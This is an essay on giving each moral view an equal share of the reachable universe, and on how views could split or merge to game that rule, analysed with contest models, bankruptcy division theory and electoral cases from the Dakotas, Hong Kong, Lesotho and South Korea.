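# Equal shares for moral views: how to count value systems, and what happens when they split or merge

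## An equal share for each moral view

Some writers on the long-term future propose that humanity divide its resources among people with different moral views, so that each group can pursue its own idea of a good world. If advanced AI makes it practical to settle other stars, those resources include much of the matter and energy in every galaxy that humanity can reach. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan for the arrival of AI systems smarter than humans in every way, includes a Space Governance Plan among its supplements.

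One simple rule would give every distinct moral view the same share, whether a billion people accept it or a thousand. Applying this rule requires counting the views, and the count can change without anyone changing their mind, because the followers of one view can register as two or the followers of two views can unite.

A *view*, or value system, is a set of moral commitments that ranks possible uses of resources. Its *holders* are the people or other agents who accept it. Under the *equal-share rule*, each of n distinct views receives 1/n of the resources, however many holders it has.

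### Dividing first, trading afterwards

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes one such division. In its example, most people want a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group accepts total utilitarianism, the theory that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing. The majority takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take all the other accessible galaxies. Each group gets a future very close to the best one possible by its own standards, because one galaxy is enough for the majority and the utilitarians lose little by giving it up. MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade could lead to this arrangement even if one group were much smaller than the other.

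People widely agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good, since these are useful for almost any purpose. But Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects this agreement to break down once everybody has plenty of these goods, which is why people would still need to trade. For example, a life engineered for the most pleasure and one engineered to satisfy the most preferences both begin with good health, but they become less alike as each is taken further.

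Trade helps when people want different things. The essay *Stratified Utopia* describes a future based on this. It separates "mundane" values (raising children, the admiration of one's peers) from "exotic" ones (maximising total wellbeing). Mundane values concern life near Earth and need only a limited amount of it, while exotic values can use any amount of matter, anywhere. By the essay's rough figures, if mundane values got 1% of the cosmos and exotic values got the rest, each would do 99% as well as if it had everything. The essay puts the chance of something like this outcome at only about 5%.

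Sometimes people don't need to divide the resources at all. Two views are *resource-compatible* when one use of the same resources can largely satisfy both. For example, people who care only about bliss and people who care mostly about wisdom could agree to create beings who are very blissful and very wise. People with similar views can be worse partners for a deal than people with dissimilar ones. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both prize worship but worship different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because no act of worship serves both deities.

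Where trade has little to offer, whoever starts with the resources decides what happens to them. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that the result of bargaining depends sensitively on how power is distributed among the bargainers, and on what would happen if they failed to agree. A calculation in Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) illustrates this. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering in them, even if that means losing most habitats. Each side scores outcomes from 0 (total defeat) to 100 (total victory), and a compromise worth *a* to the welfarists can be worth up to 100 − *a*²/100 to the ecologists. Tomasik applies the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. If the welfarists have a 20% chance of winning a fight, the deal is worth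 about 34 to them and 88 to the ecologists. With even odds, it is worth about 61 and 63. Both sides do better than they could expect to by fighting in each case, but the welfarists get much less when they start out weaker.

We may also get only one chance to set the shares. Tomasik suggests that the easiest time to divide the reachable universe is before the first self-replicating probes leave, because a single round of negotiation across the Virgo Supercluster would take 110 million years.

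### What a starting share could rest on

Tomasik concedes that people's intuitions about fairness and democracy favour an equal say for everyone, but argues that compromises are "necessarily weighted by power" because a faction that could get more by fighting has no reason to agree to one. This argument is about which bargains will hold, and leaves open which would be fair. Most of the routes in *Stratified Utopia* use a similar weighting, based on initial wealth in a market, strategic advantage in war, leverage in bargaining, or the preferences of an autocrat. In the fifth route, an AI system acts on what humanity would want after idealised reflection, and the weight of each set of values is the consideration the system gives it.

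A second option could be to give each person an equal share. Brown's *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation* discusses the principle that the money value of the planet's natural resources should be split evenly among everyone alive, an idea most associated with the philosopher Hillel Steiner. If this principle were extended from Earth to the galaxies and like-minded people pooled their shares, each view would get resources in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

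Shares could also follow one person's *credence* in each moral theory, which is their degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the theory is true. Bostrom (2009) imagines a parliament to which each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this idea into a detailed procedure.

Under the equal-share rule, a moral view's share does not depend on power, population or probability. No one appears to have published a full scheme with a list of views, a test for admitting new ones and an equal portion of resources for each. The closest proposal is probably Leicht (2023), which also concerns a single person's uncertainty. To give moral theories "equal say", Leicht rescales each theory's scores so that they add up to the same total across the available options. This equalises the scales on which theories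 score options, but it does not allocate resources, and a theory's influence on the final decision still depends on the person's credence in it.

The missing scheme would have to settle whether egoism is one view or many. Tomasik pictures value systems as traders in an economy, and observes that each egoist has a separate goal, since each wants good things for a different person. Most of the traders might therefore be egoists, alongside a few very large ones such as the utilitarians. If every trader got the same share, the egoists would get nearly everything. A scheme could avoid this by treating egoism as one view, but it would then have to explain why people who want incompatible things count as holding the same view.

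### The case for equal standing

Still, the rule has attractions, most obviously that it protects small views. A view held by a fraction *f* of the population gets more under equal shares than under shares by headcount whenever *f* is below 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of views. Forethought is interested in futures where only a minority, perhaps as few as one person in a million, comes to accept the correct moral view and acts on it. By headcount, such a group starts with a millionth of the resources. If there are a hundred views, the equal-share rule gives it a hundredth, ten thousand times as much. Majority rule could leave it with less than a millionth, since a majority can ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly.

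The value of this protection depends on the moral view. A millionth of the reachable universe is more than enough for people who want one preserved planet, but a larger share matters to people for whom twice the resources are twice as good.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* gives another reason to want rare views represented. A powerful person with an unusual view can champion it, using AI labour to work out its strongest version and then persuading others, who may see some good in it that they had overlooked. The essay estimates that most of this benefit is reached with about 10,000 powerholders. This is a good argument for making sure that somebody with resources holds the view, but a weak one for equal shares, because a champion needs only enough to develop and spread the idea, which may be far less than 1/n of all resources. The essay also models "destroyers", people who want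 to ruin a great deal of value. If one destroyer could do so alone, the essay's guesses imply that adding powerholders beyond about 10,000 does more harm than good. The equal-share rule would give a destructive view with a handful of holders as much as any other view.

The rule might also hedge against majority error. Majorities have been badly wrong before, for instance about slavery. Forethought points out that past victims could often protest and organise, but chickens can't, and designers could build digital minds that never do. Dividing by headcount puts most of the resources behind whatever the majority believes at the time, whereas equal shares guarantee the correct view 1/n of the resources, provided it is one of the n views on the list.

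The guarantee removes risk but does not always raise the expected value. Suppose each of n views is equally likely to be correct and value rises in proportion to resources. The correct view's expected share is then 1/n under any division, because the shares add up to one and each view has the same chance of being correct. Equal shares do raise the expected value if returns diminish. For example, if value grows with the square root of resources and three views split the total 75%, 18.75% and 6.25%, the expected value is about 0.52 of what the correct view could achieve with all the resources. Equal thirds raise it to about 0.58.

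Both calculations assume that popularity is no evidence of truth. If it is, the best hedge gives more weight to the larger views. Forethought gives a reason to think popularity is poor evidence, since people often adopt the morals that are convenient to profess. For example, the Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

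The last argument is from symmetry. If no one can show that one view deserves more than another, an impartial arbiter has no ground for favouring any of them, and an equal split is the only division that stays the same when the views swap names. This reasoning is right but incomplete. An arbiter who sees that one view has six billion holders and another has half a billion can tell them apart, and needs a reason to disregard the difference. Many would say that people, not views, have claims to resources. The argument also takes the list of views as given.

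### Three views, then four

Suppose that eight billion people hold three views. View A has 6 billion holders, B has 1.5 billion and C has 0.5 billion. Under the equal-share rule each view gets a third, so C gets twelve times as much per holder as A. Now suppose the holders of A say that they have always held two different views. If the arbiter accepts this, there are four views with a quarter each, and the original holders of A have half the total instead of a third.

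| View | Holders | Share by headcount | Equal share, three views | Equal share after A becomes two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 billion | 75% | 33.3% | 50% (two shares of 25%) |
| B | 1.5 billion | 18.75% | 33.3% | 25% |
| C | 0.5 billion | 6.25% | 33.3% | 25% |

B and C have each lost a twelfth of the total. Nobody was born or converted, and for all the arbiter knows, nobody in A wants anything different from before. A larger share is an obvious motive for making the announcement.

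This is *splitting*, in which one view is counted as several. *Merging* is the reverse, and A's two halves would lose what they had gained if they merged. An allocation has *partition dependence* if it changes when someone groups the same options differently. Shares by headcount do not have it, because the number of holders is a *conserved weight*, a quantity whose total stays the same through a split or a merger. The shares of the 6 billion add up to 75% however they divide themselves.

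The arbiter could refuse the announcement only with an account of *individuation*, that is, of when two sets of commitments are one view and when they are two. Annie and Bob are a hard case. They agree that worship is what matters, which suggests they share one view, but neither would give up a galaxy to the other's deity.

### Many people, or one person in doubt

The same arithmetic applies to two problems. In the first, many people with different views have to divide resources among themselves. In the second, one person gives some credence to several moral theories, which philosophers call *moral uncertainty*, and must still decide what to do. Bostrom's parliament addresses the second problem. *Stratified Utopia* addresses both, since its author has a mix of mundane and exotic values and expects the same division of the cosmos to suit a person or a population with mixed values.

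Counting causes the same trouble with credences. Suppose someone has no idea which of three theories is true and gives each a credence of one third. If they then notice that one theory has two versions and divide their credence equally among the four options, that theory's share rises from one third to one half. They can avoid this by settling their credence in the theory first and then dividing that third between its versions. Credence is then a conserved weight too, because splitting a theory doesn't change its total.

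Worries about strategy and about fairness to holders apply when many people hold different moral views, but not when one person is uncertain which view is true. A theory that one person is considering cannot split on purpose to win more delegates, and giving it a small weight is not unfair to it. With many people, there is also no single set of credences to supply the weights, because people who disagree about morality will usually disagree about how likely each view is to be true.

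## How splitting and merging change a view's total share

When the arbiter accepted that view A had always been two views, A's holders went from a third of the resources to half. In general, each entry gets an equal share, so if the holders of a view register *a* entries and everyone else registers *b*, those holders together get a/(a + b) of the total.

Suppose there are n views, and the holders of one view split it into m entries. The other n − 1 views still have one entry each, so the list grows to n + m − 1 entries, and the split view's total share rises from 1/n to m/(n + m − 1). If there are three views and one is split into ten entries, its total share rises from 33% to 83%, and the other two views drop from 33% to about 8% each.

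A view's first few entries add the most to its share. With three views, a view's second entry adds 17 percentage points, its third adds 10 and its tenth adds less than 2. Splitting can't get a view everything, but it doesn't take many entries to get most of the resources. The holders of one view among a hundred would need 99 entries to get half of all resources, and 891 to get nine tenths.

Merging, by contrast, lowers the joint share of the views that merge, unless every view joins and the single remaining entry gets the whole. If k of the n views merge, the list shrinks to n − k + 1 entries, and their joint share goes from k/n to 1/(n − k + 1). For example, when four views out of ten merge, their joint share falls from 40% to about 14%, and the joint share of the other six rises from 60% to about 86%.

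So under the equal-share rule, groups lose resources by agreeing. Suppose four churches settle the doctrinal dispute that divided them. They now hold one view, and if they register honestly they lose almost two thirds of their resources, so they have a good reason to keep claiming that they disagree. Their rivals would gain if the arbiter ruled that the four churches had held one view all along. Each group would like the arbiter to distinguish more finely among its own members' views than among everyone else's.

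A sincere split changes the shares exactly as much as one made in bad faith, and so does a new view that somebody has just thought of.

### A contest in splitting

If one group can gain by splitting, so can the others. Economists' standard model for this kind of competition is the Tullock contest. People spend resources to win a prize, each person's expected portion equals their share of the total spending, and nobody gets their spending back. *One Node, Two Roles* (2026) traces the model to two papers that Gordon Tullock published in 1975 and 1980.

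A *family* is all the holders of one original view, however many entries they register. There are N families, and each gives up a fraction c of all the resources at stake for every entry it registers. This might represent the work of writing a separate doctrine and getting it past the arbiter. A family with m of the M entries on the list ends up with m/M − cm of the resources.

One more entry raises the family's share by about (M − m)/M², so the family should keep adding entries until this gain has fallen to c. If all the families are alike, M equals Nm, and the condition becomes (N − 1)/(N²m) = c. Rearranging gives the number of entries per family in equilibrium, where no family can do better by changing its own number:

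m = (N − 1)/(N²c)

If there are three families and each entry uses 0.1% of the total resources, each family makes about 222 entries. Each family's share stays at a third, but it uses about 22% of the total on entries and has a ninth left. Together, the three families use two thirds of the resources on splitting.

All three families would be better off with one entry each, but that arrangement is unstable. If two families made one entry each, the third would do best by making about 43, which would bring it 96% of the resources for about 4% in costs. The other two would then have a strong reason to respond.

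Reducing c, the resources each entry requires, doesn't reduce the waste. Families use Nmc in total, which equals (N − 1)/N for any c, so halving c doubles the number of entries. The waste grows with the number of families. With ten families, splitting uses 90% of the resources and each family keeps 1%.

Families may also differ in how much it costs them to split. If one of two families pays half as much per entry as the other, it ends up with two thirds of the list. *Beyond Winner-Take-All Procurement Auctions* (2026) notes that a bidder in a Tullock contest gains nothing by submitting several bids instead of one, because only total spending matters. So if splitting is costly and entries cost everyone the same, the equal-share rule gives each family a share proportional to what it spends on entries. The rule would then lose part of its appeal, which was that a view's share did not depend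 on its holders' power.

This model is only an illustration. It assumes that the arbiter accepts every entry, that each family acts as one body, and that twice the resources are twice as good for everyone. People who want a single preserved planet would stop splitting once they had it, so most of the competition would probably be among people who could use any amount of matter for what they value.

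The arbiter could deter splitting by charging a fee for each entry, but honest families would also have to pay it. If nobody else has split, a second entry raises a family's share from 1/N to 2/(N + 1), and the fee has to be at least as large as the difference. With three families, that is a sixth of all resources, so three honest families would together pay half the total. With a hundred families, the fee has to be at least about 0.98% of the total, which is nearly all of an honest family's 1% share. The arbiter could return the money, but not as an equal refund per entry, since this would cancel the deterrent.

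Courts have a similar problem with people who exaggerate what they are owed. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (Zumer, Segal-Halevi and Sarne, 2026) points out that when a court demands evidence, it makes true claims expensive as well as false ones. Charging much more for false claims would be an obvious improvement. An arbiter of moral views could do the same with sham entries, but would first have to work out which entries are shams.

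### Dividing a bankrupt estate

An exact theory of splitting and merging exists for *claims problems*, in which people have claims on an estate too small to pay them all. The usual example is a bankrupt firm and its creditors. The formal model comes from O'Neill (1980), in *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud*. De Frutos (1999) observes in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* that creditors can often regroup. For example, a bank can transfer parts of its claim to its subsidiaries, and a married couple can present themselves as one creditor.

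Courts most often use the *proportional rule*, under which everyone gets the same fraction of their claim. Under *constrained equal awards*, which goes back to Maimonides, everyone gets the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claimed. Under *constrained equal losses*, everyone falls short of their claim by the same amount, except that nobody goes below zero.

*Bi-Compositional Division Rules* (Schlegel, 2026) gives a small example of how the last two rules respond to regrouping. Two people each claim 2 units, but only 2 units are available, so each gets 1 under either rule. One of them then splits their claim into two claims of 1.

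Under constrained equal awards, each of the three claims gets 2/3, so the person who split gets 4/3 in total instead of 1. Under constrained equal losses, the three claims share the shortfall of 2 units equally, so each loses 2/3. The two small claims get 1/3 each, which leaves the person who split with 2/3 instead of 1. Merging helps under this rule, because two people with claims of 1 each would raise their joint award from 2/3 to 1 by combining them.

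The three views from the earlier example show how these rules affect minorities. Suppose each of the eight billion holders claims one unit of resources, but there are only four billion units. View A, which has six billion holders, then splits into two views with three billion holders each.

| Rule | A's total, before and after A splits | B (1.5 billion holders) | C (0.5 billion holders) |
|---|---|---|---|
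| Constrained equal awards | 50% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 29.2% | 12.5% → 12.5% |
| Proportional | 75% → 75% | 18.75% → 18.75% | 6.25% → 6.25% |
| Constrained equal losses | 100% → 91.7% | 0% → 8.3% | 0% → 0% |

Constrained equal losses deters A from splitting, but it leaves B and C with nothing. That makes it a poor substitute for anyone who favors equal shares because they protect small views.

Some rules can reward either splitting or merging, depending on how much there is to divide. The Talmud rule works like constrained equal awards when the estate is less than half the total claims, and like constrained equal losses when it is more. In an example from De Frutos, four creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400. If the estate is 400, the largest creditor gets 125, but could get 175 by splitting into two creditors who claim 200 each. If the estate is 700, the two smallest creditors get about 167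 between them, but could get 200 by merging.

In all these cases, people gain by splitting their claims if the rule gives small claims more per unit than large ones, and by combining them if it gives large claims more per unit.

The equal-share rule is like constrained equal awards without the rule that caps each creditor's award at the amount claimed. Under constrained equal awards, a creditor who splits a claim of 100 can never get more than 100 in total, because the caps on the parts add up to the original claim. Entries under the equal-share rule have no caps, so only the total resources limit what a family can get.

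### Why only proportional shares resist both

A rule that removes the temptation to split or merge must keep a group's total award the same when the group does either. People would split if that raised their total, and separate claimants could gain by merging if splitting lowered it. The proportional rule follows in four steps from this requirement and the assumption that the whole estate is always distributed. In these steps, E is the estate and C is the sum of all claims.

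1. **An award depends only on the size of the claim.** Take someone with a claim of x and let all the other claimants merge. Their joint award cannot change, and since the rule pays out the whole estate, the award for x cannot change either. So it makes no difference how the others are grouped. It also makes no difference whose name is on the claim, because people could otherwise gain by registering it under a partner's name. For a given E and C, we can therefore write the award as f(x).

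2. **Awards add up.** Someone with a claim of x + y can split it into x and y, and their total must stay the same. So f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y). Mathematicians call this property *additivity*.

3. **Fractions of the total get the same fraction of the estate.** Divide C into t equal claims. By the first step they all get the same award, which must be E/t. Someone who holds s of them gets sE/t, so a claim to three eighths of the total gets three eighths of the estate.

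4. **The same holds for claims that are not exact fractions.** If awards are never negative, additivity implies that a larger claim never gets less than a smaller one. Suppose someone's claim is 1/√2 of the total, or about 0.7071. It must get at least 70% of the estate and at most 71%, by comparison with claims of exactly those sizes. Finer fractions narrow the gap to between 70.7% and 70.8%, and so on without end. The only award that satisfies all these bounds is xE/C.

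This is close to de Frutos's proof that only the proportional rule is immune to both splitting and merging. O'Neill had earlier derived the same rule using additional assumptions, including that equal claims get equal awards and that awards vary continuously with claims at one or more points. De Frutos showed that these assumptions are unnecessary.

Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai (2005), in *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations*, prove a more general version. It requires at least three potential claimants and a rule that applies to every way of regrouping the same total. The rule must also distribute the full amount, and its awards must meet a mild boundedness condition, which they do if they are never negative. Without boundedness the fourth step fails, because some erratic functions are additive but not linear. The awards must also be finely divisible. If they have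 to be whole numbers, as with seats in a parliament, no rule meets all the conditions.

The theorem's conclusion is hard to avoid by weakening its requirements. Ju and colleagues show that it is enough to prevent gains from splitting one claim into two or merging two into one, without considering larger groups. *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems* (Calleja and Llerena Garrés, 2022) weakens the requirement further by considering only cases where identical agents merge or an agent splits into identical ones. The proportional rule is still the only one that qualifies if awards also never fall as claims rise, or if they vary continuously with claims. This matters for moral views because the easiest way to create a second entry is to copy the first exactly.

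The same result as in bankruptcy appears in Bitcoin mining, where one miner can pose as several, or several as one. Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards*, found that rewarding miners in proportion to their computing work is the only rule with a certain set of properties, including resistance to false identities and collusion.

Ju and colleagues also apply their theorem to probabilities. States of the world replace claimants, and their probabilities replace claims. When someone learns that some states are impossible, they follow the proportional rule by scaling up the remaining probabilities by a common factor, as in Bayes' rule. The new probability of an event doesn't depend on how finely they had divided it into states.

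### What a list of moral views lacks

Equal division does pass one of the tests in this theory. If the list of claimants is fixed and they can only transfer parts of their claims to one another, no group can gain, because the size of a claim doesn't affect the award. But if people can add names to the list, a group can gain, because a new name with no claim still gets a full share. A moral view with no sincere holders would also get a full share if the arbiter accepted it.

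An equal-share rule is therefore safe only if there is a fixed criterion for what counts as a separate view, so that people cannot lengthen the list by dividing a view artificially. The criterion does not have to discourage merging, since merging never increases the views' combined share under equal shares. De Frutos similarly argues that an income tax system does not need to be immune to both merging and splitting, because a married couple may be able to file jointly but one taxpayer cannot become two. If splitting a moral view were as impractical as splitting a taxpayer, strategic behaviour would pose little threat to an equal-share rule.

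But a criterion strict enough to block every sham split will probably also rule out some real differences. If the arbiter wrongly counts four of ten views as one, that is a forced merger, and their holders lose as much as if they had chosen to merge. So a stricter criterion is not necessarily more cautious. The arbiter needs a criterion that identifies the differences that matter and that people cannot satisfy by rewording their beliefs.

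The alternative is to divide in proportion to a weight whose total stays the same when a view splits or merges. Creditors already have such a weight in the amount they are owed, since a debt of 400 can be split into two debts of 200 but not two of 400. The claims made on behalf of moral views can grow when a view splits. Total utilitarians could use every galaxy, and if they split over a detail of how to measure wellbeing, each sect could still use every galaxy, so their combined claim would double.

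Counting principles is no better. Someone who believes in promoting wellbeing can restate that principle as two, one about humans and one about other animals, without changing what they would do in any situation. The number of pages in a view's official doctrine would be even easier to inflate.

The total number of holders stays the same when views split or merge, and so does one person's total credence. Either could serve as the weight in a proportional rule, and the version of the theorem in Ju and colleagues also allows a mixture, such as dividing half the resources by one weight and half by the other. A proportional rule removes the gain from regrouping a claim but not the gain from exaggerating it. For example, a movement that could no longer profit by posing as ten movements could still profit by inventing members. Zumer and colleagues find that the rule induces honest reports only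 if proving a true claim costs nothing and each false unit claimed costs at least one unit.

Another, more basic difficulty is that the equal-share rule was meant to exclude both of these weights, so anyone who adopts either one solves the problem of splitting by giving up equal shares.

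## Groups that split or merged to gain seats

The United States Senate comes close to an equal-share rule. Each state has two seats, whatever its population, so a party gains when a region that supports it joins the Union as two states instead of one. Congress has to consent to every new state, which serves as a safeguard.

### Two Dakotas

By the late 1880s more than half a million people lived in Dakota Territory, and Republicans expected to win elections there. In 1888 the Democratic majority in the House of Representatives blocked a bill to divide the territory. Democrats suspected that Republicans wanted four new senators instead of two, according to the North Dakota broadcaster Prairie Public (2022). Republicans campaigned on a two-state plan that year and won. In February 1889 Congress passed an act that divided Dakota and allowed both halves, along with Montana and Washington, to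 become states. Members of both parties voted for it, according to Snopes' *Was Dakota Territory Split Into 2 States To Get More Republican Senators?*, and the outgoing Democratic president, Grover Cleveland, signed it.

In 1890 North Dakota had 190,983 inhabitants and South Dakota had 348,600. Splitting Dakota into two states gave it one senator for about every 135,000 people instead of every 270,000, and raised its share of the Senate from 2 seats in 82 to 4 in 84. The split probably didn't decide who controlled the chamber. *February 21, 2026*, an entry in a historian's newsletter (Richardson 2026), gives the expected result as 47 Republicans to 37 Democrats. With one Dakota, it would have been 45 to 37.

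Dakotans also had reasons of their own to want two states. They thought of themselves as northerners or southerners, and relations worsened after 1883, when northerners moved the capital from Yankton to Bismarck. The southerners had drafted their own constitution. But party interest seems to have mattered more to Congress than whether the two halves were different enough to be separate states. Richardson describes each party blocking territories that it expected to favour the other. So although the division between Dakotans was real, separate statehood had to wait until the party that would benefit from it had won an election.

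### Cheap seats in Hong Kong

A group can also gain seats by splitting when seats depend on votes. After its 1997 handover from Britain to China, Hong Kong used the *largest-remainder method* to choose its directly elected lawmakers. Officials divided the votes in a district by the number of seats to get a quota, and each party list received one seat for every full quota of votes. Any remaining seats went to the lists with the most votes left over, one seat per list.

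Winning a seat with leftover votes takes fewer votes than winning one with a full quota. *Electoral Formula and Fragmentation in Hong Kong* (Carey 2017) gives an example with six seats and four lists, which have 405, 325, 185 and 85 votes. The quota is about 167, and the lists get two, two, one and one seats. If the largest party had instead run three lists with 135 votes each, none would have reached the quota, but each would have had more leftover votes than the smallest party's 85. The largest party would have won three seats and the smallest none.

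Under this method, a party can split too far. If the largest party ran five lists with 81 votes each, all five would fall behind the smallest party, and the largest party would be back to two seats. A party therefore has to predict its support and spread it evenly. The equal-share rule has no such limit on splitting, because an entry needs no votes.

Hong Kong's parties learned to split their candidates across several lists to gain seats. In 2000 the Democratic Party ran two lists in one district and three in another, and by 2012 the largest pro-Beijing party ran several lists in each of three districts. Carey found that the two main camps won about half their seats with full quotas in the first three elections after the handover, but won only 3 of 34 that way in 2012. The vote share of the largest party in each election fell from 43% in 1998 to 17% in 2016.

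Some of this fragmentation came from real disagreements, such as those between the Localists and the older pro-democracy parties. But there was also a real incentive to split. When Carey recalculated the elections of 2008, 2012 and 2016 as if the pro-democracy camp had run a single list in each district, its average seat bonus (the amount by which its share of seats exceeded its share of votes) was zero.

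Colombia used the same method for most of the twentieth century, and its politicians called the tactic "operation wasps". In Bogotá in 2002, 256 lists competed for 18 seats and none reached the quota. In 2006 the country changed its formula and limited each party to one list per district. Hong Kong kept the largest-remainder method until 2021, when Beijing replaced the whole list system (Ng, *An Exploration of the Electoral Systems*).

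### Decoy parties in Lesotho and South Korea

Some countries combine local constituencies with *compensatory seats*, which go to parties that won fewer constituencies than their national support would justify. A party can exploit this by splitting in two, so that one part wins constituencies and the other collects compensatory seats.

In 2007 each voter in Lesotho had two ballots, one for a local candidate and one for a party. The party ballots determined how many of the 120 seats each party was entitled to, and 40 compensatory seats made up any shortfall. The governing Lesotho Congress for Democracy (LCD) had received no compensatory seats in 2002. Election Passport's *Lesotho* shows that it won 79 constituencies, more than the 66 seats its party votes entitled it to.

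Before the 2007 election, the LCD agreed with the small National Independent Party (NIP) that the LCD would run only in constituencies and the NIP only on the party ballot, and that both would ask their supporters to vote accordingly. LCD politicians took many of the places on the NIP's list, including the prime minister, who was sixth. The main opposition party, the All Basotho Convention (ABC), made a similar pact with the Lesotho Workers' Party (LWP).

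*Mixed Member Proportional electoral system manipulated* (Elklit 2008) compares the election result with an estimate of the result if each alliance had run as one party. The last row of the table follows from the same figures and covers the 119 seats filled on election day or through compensation.

| | Constituency seats | Compensatory seats | Total | Estimate if each alliance had been one party |
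|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCD and NIP | 61 | 21 | 82 | 62 |
| ABC and LWP | 17 | 10 | 27 | 29 |
| All other parties | 1 | 9 | 10 | 28 |

The governing alliance gained 20 seats, and the parties outside the two alliances lost 18. The ABC also lost seats, even though it had copied the tactic, because it had won too few constituencies for the tactic to help much.

A small party challenged the allocation, but the High Court upheld it. *The Never-Ending Story of Law and the Electoral System in Lesotho* (Nyane, 2017) explains that the electoral law let parties skip either ballot, and that it required officials to treat an alliance as one party only if the alliance had contested the constituencies as one. Nyane criticises the court for following the wording of the law at the expense of the constitution, which required proportional representation across the whole assembly. In 2011 Lesotho banned parties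 from listing candidates who had run for another party. It also replaced the two ballots with one that counts for both the local candidate and the candidate's party.

South Korea's experience was similar. To help small parties, it introduced partial compensation for its 2020 election, under which a party that won many constituencies would get fewer of the 47 proportional seats. The conservative Liberty Korea Party, which had opposed the change, created a separate "satellite" party to run for those seats. The Democratic Party criticised this and then created its own. Both satellites merged back into their parent parties after the election (Korea Times, 2024).

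The satellites won 19 and 17 of the 47 seats, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Satellite Parties of Democratic and United Party's Trick*. The two main parties had won 30 under the old system in 2016, so their combined share of the proportional seats rose from 64% to 77% after a reform that was supposed to reduce it. The comparison is rough, because a third party did unusually well in 2016. In 2024 both main parties used satellites again and won another 32 proportional seats between them. Each called the other's satellite a trick, but both treated forming one as inevitable, The Asia Business Daily reported. Families of views face the same trap when they compete with each other.

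South Korea's courts have not acted against the satellite parties. The Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that their participation was not illegal, and in 2023 the Constitutional Court dismissed a complaint from the small Justice Party about how one of them was registered. A bill to cut state subsidies for parties that merge with their satellites also failed. Lee Hae-ram (2026), in the Korean newspaper *Financial News*, reports that politicians on both sides criticise the system but cannot agree on a replacement. A researcher at the Democratic Party's think tank warns that satellites will appear a third time in 2028 unless the rules change.

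### How rounding rewards splitting or merging

Colombia's new formula was the *D'Hondt method*, which Americans know as Jefferson's method. It is one of the *divisor methods*. Officials choose a number of votes per seat, called the divisor, then divide each party's votes by it and round the result to a whole number. They adjust the divisor until the seats add up to the right total. Jefferson's method always rounds down, and Adams's method always rounds up.

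Whether parties can gain seats by merging or by splitting depends on whether the method rounds down or up. Jefferson's method rounds down, so two parties with enough votes for 1.6 and 1.5 seats get one seat each, but if they merge they have enough for 3.1 and get three. This makes one seat too many, so the number of votes required per seat has to rise until some party loses one. Even if the merged party loses that seat, it still has the two it started with. Merging therefore never loses seats under Jefferson's method, and it gains at most one seat for each pair of parties that merge. Adams's method rounds up, so the same argument works in reverse. Parties with enough votes for 1.2 and 1.3 seats would get four seats apart but only three together, so splitting can gain seats and never loses them.

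In their 1982 book *Fair Representation*, Michel Balinski and Peyton Young showed that, among divisor methods, only Jefferson's guarantees that a coalition never loses seats by forming, and only Adams's guarantees that a party never loses seats by splitting. Methods in between, such as Webster's, which rounds to the nearest whole number, can reward either merging or splitting, depending on the votes.

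An easier way to calculate a D'Hondt result is to divide each party's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the seats to the largest resulting numbers. Suppose there are five seats and three parties, with 48, 27 and 25 votes.

| Divide by | Party with 48 | Party with 27 | Party with 25 | The two smaller parties merged (52) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 27 | 25 | 52 |
| 2 | 24 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 26 |
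| 3 | 16 | 9 | 8.3 | 17.3 |

With three separate parties, the five largest numbers are 48, 27, 25, 24 and 16, so the parties get three, one and one seats. If the two smaller parties merge, the five largest are 52, 48, 26, 24 and 17.3. The merged party gets three seats and the other party drops from three to two, although nobody has changed their vote.

Adams's method would give the three separate parties two, two and one seats. The largest party could then take three seats by splitting into three lists of 16 votes each, because every list with any votes gets at least one seat. When there are exactly as many seats as lists, each list gets one seat regardless of its votes, which is the equal-share rule. In this sense, the equal-share rule is an extreme case of Adams's method, the divisor method that most favours splitting.

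An arbiter might use D'Hondt to discourage splitting, but its bias towards large groups is controversial. The governing parties in the German state of Hesse brought D'Hondt back for local elections in 2025, and the state's constitutional court has since struck the change down, as Verfassungsblog's *Hessischer Eigensinn* (2026) reports. The bias also shrinks as the number of seats grows, because one extra seat is a fifth of a five-seat district but only 0.2% of a 500-seat parliament. With billions of galaxies to divide, any divisor method would give nearly proportional shares, but it would need votes, or some other measure of size, for every view.

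### What it costs to stop splitting

A rule that existing members must consent to new ones doesn't depend on votes or territory, so it could work for a list of moral views. But every admission cuts each existing view's share from 1/n to 1/(n + 1), which gives members a reason to refuse sincere newcomers as well as shams. A view with no allies on the list would probably have the most trouble getting in, even if it were the most original. A majority could also admit copies of its own views. If admission took a simple majority, six allied views out of ten could add ten more allies and raise their joint share from 60% to 80%. Dakota's admission depended on a similar calculation, but land limited the claims there, since two states can't both contain Bismarck the way two sects can both claim the same founder.

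A minimum size is harder to manipulate. If every entry needs at least 5% of all holders, views A, B and C from the earlier example, with 75%, 18.75% and 6.25% of the holders, can register at most 15, 3 and 1 entries. If each registered its maximum, A would get 79% of the resources, B 16% and C 5%. These shares are close to what they would get by headcount, so a threshold limits splitting largely by making shares depend on headcount again.

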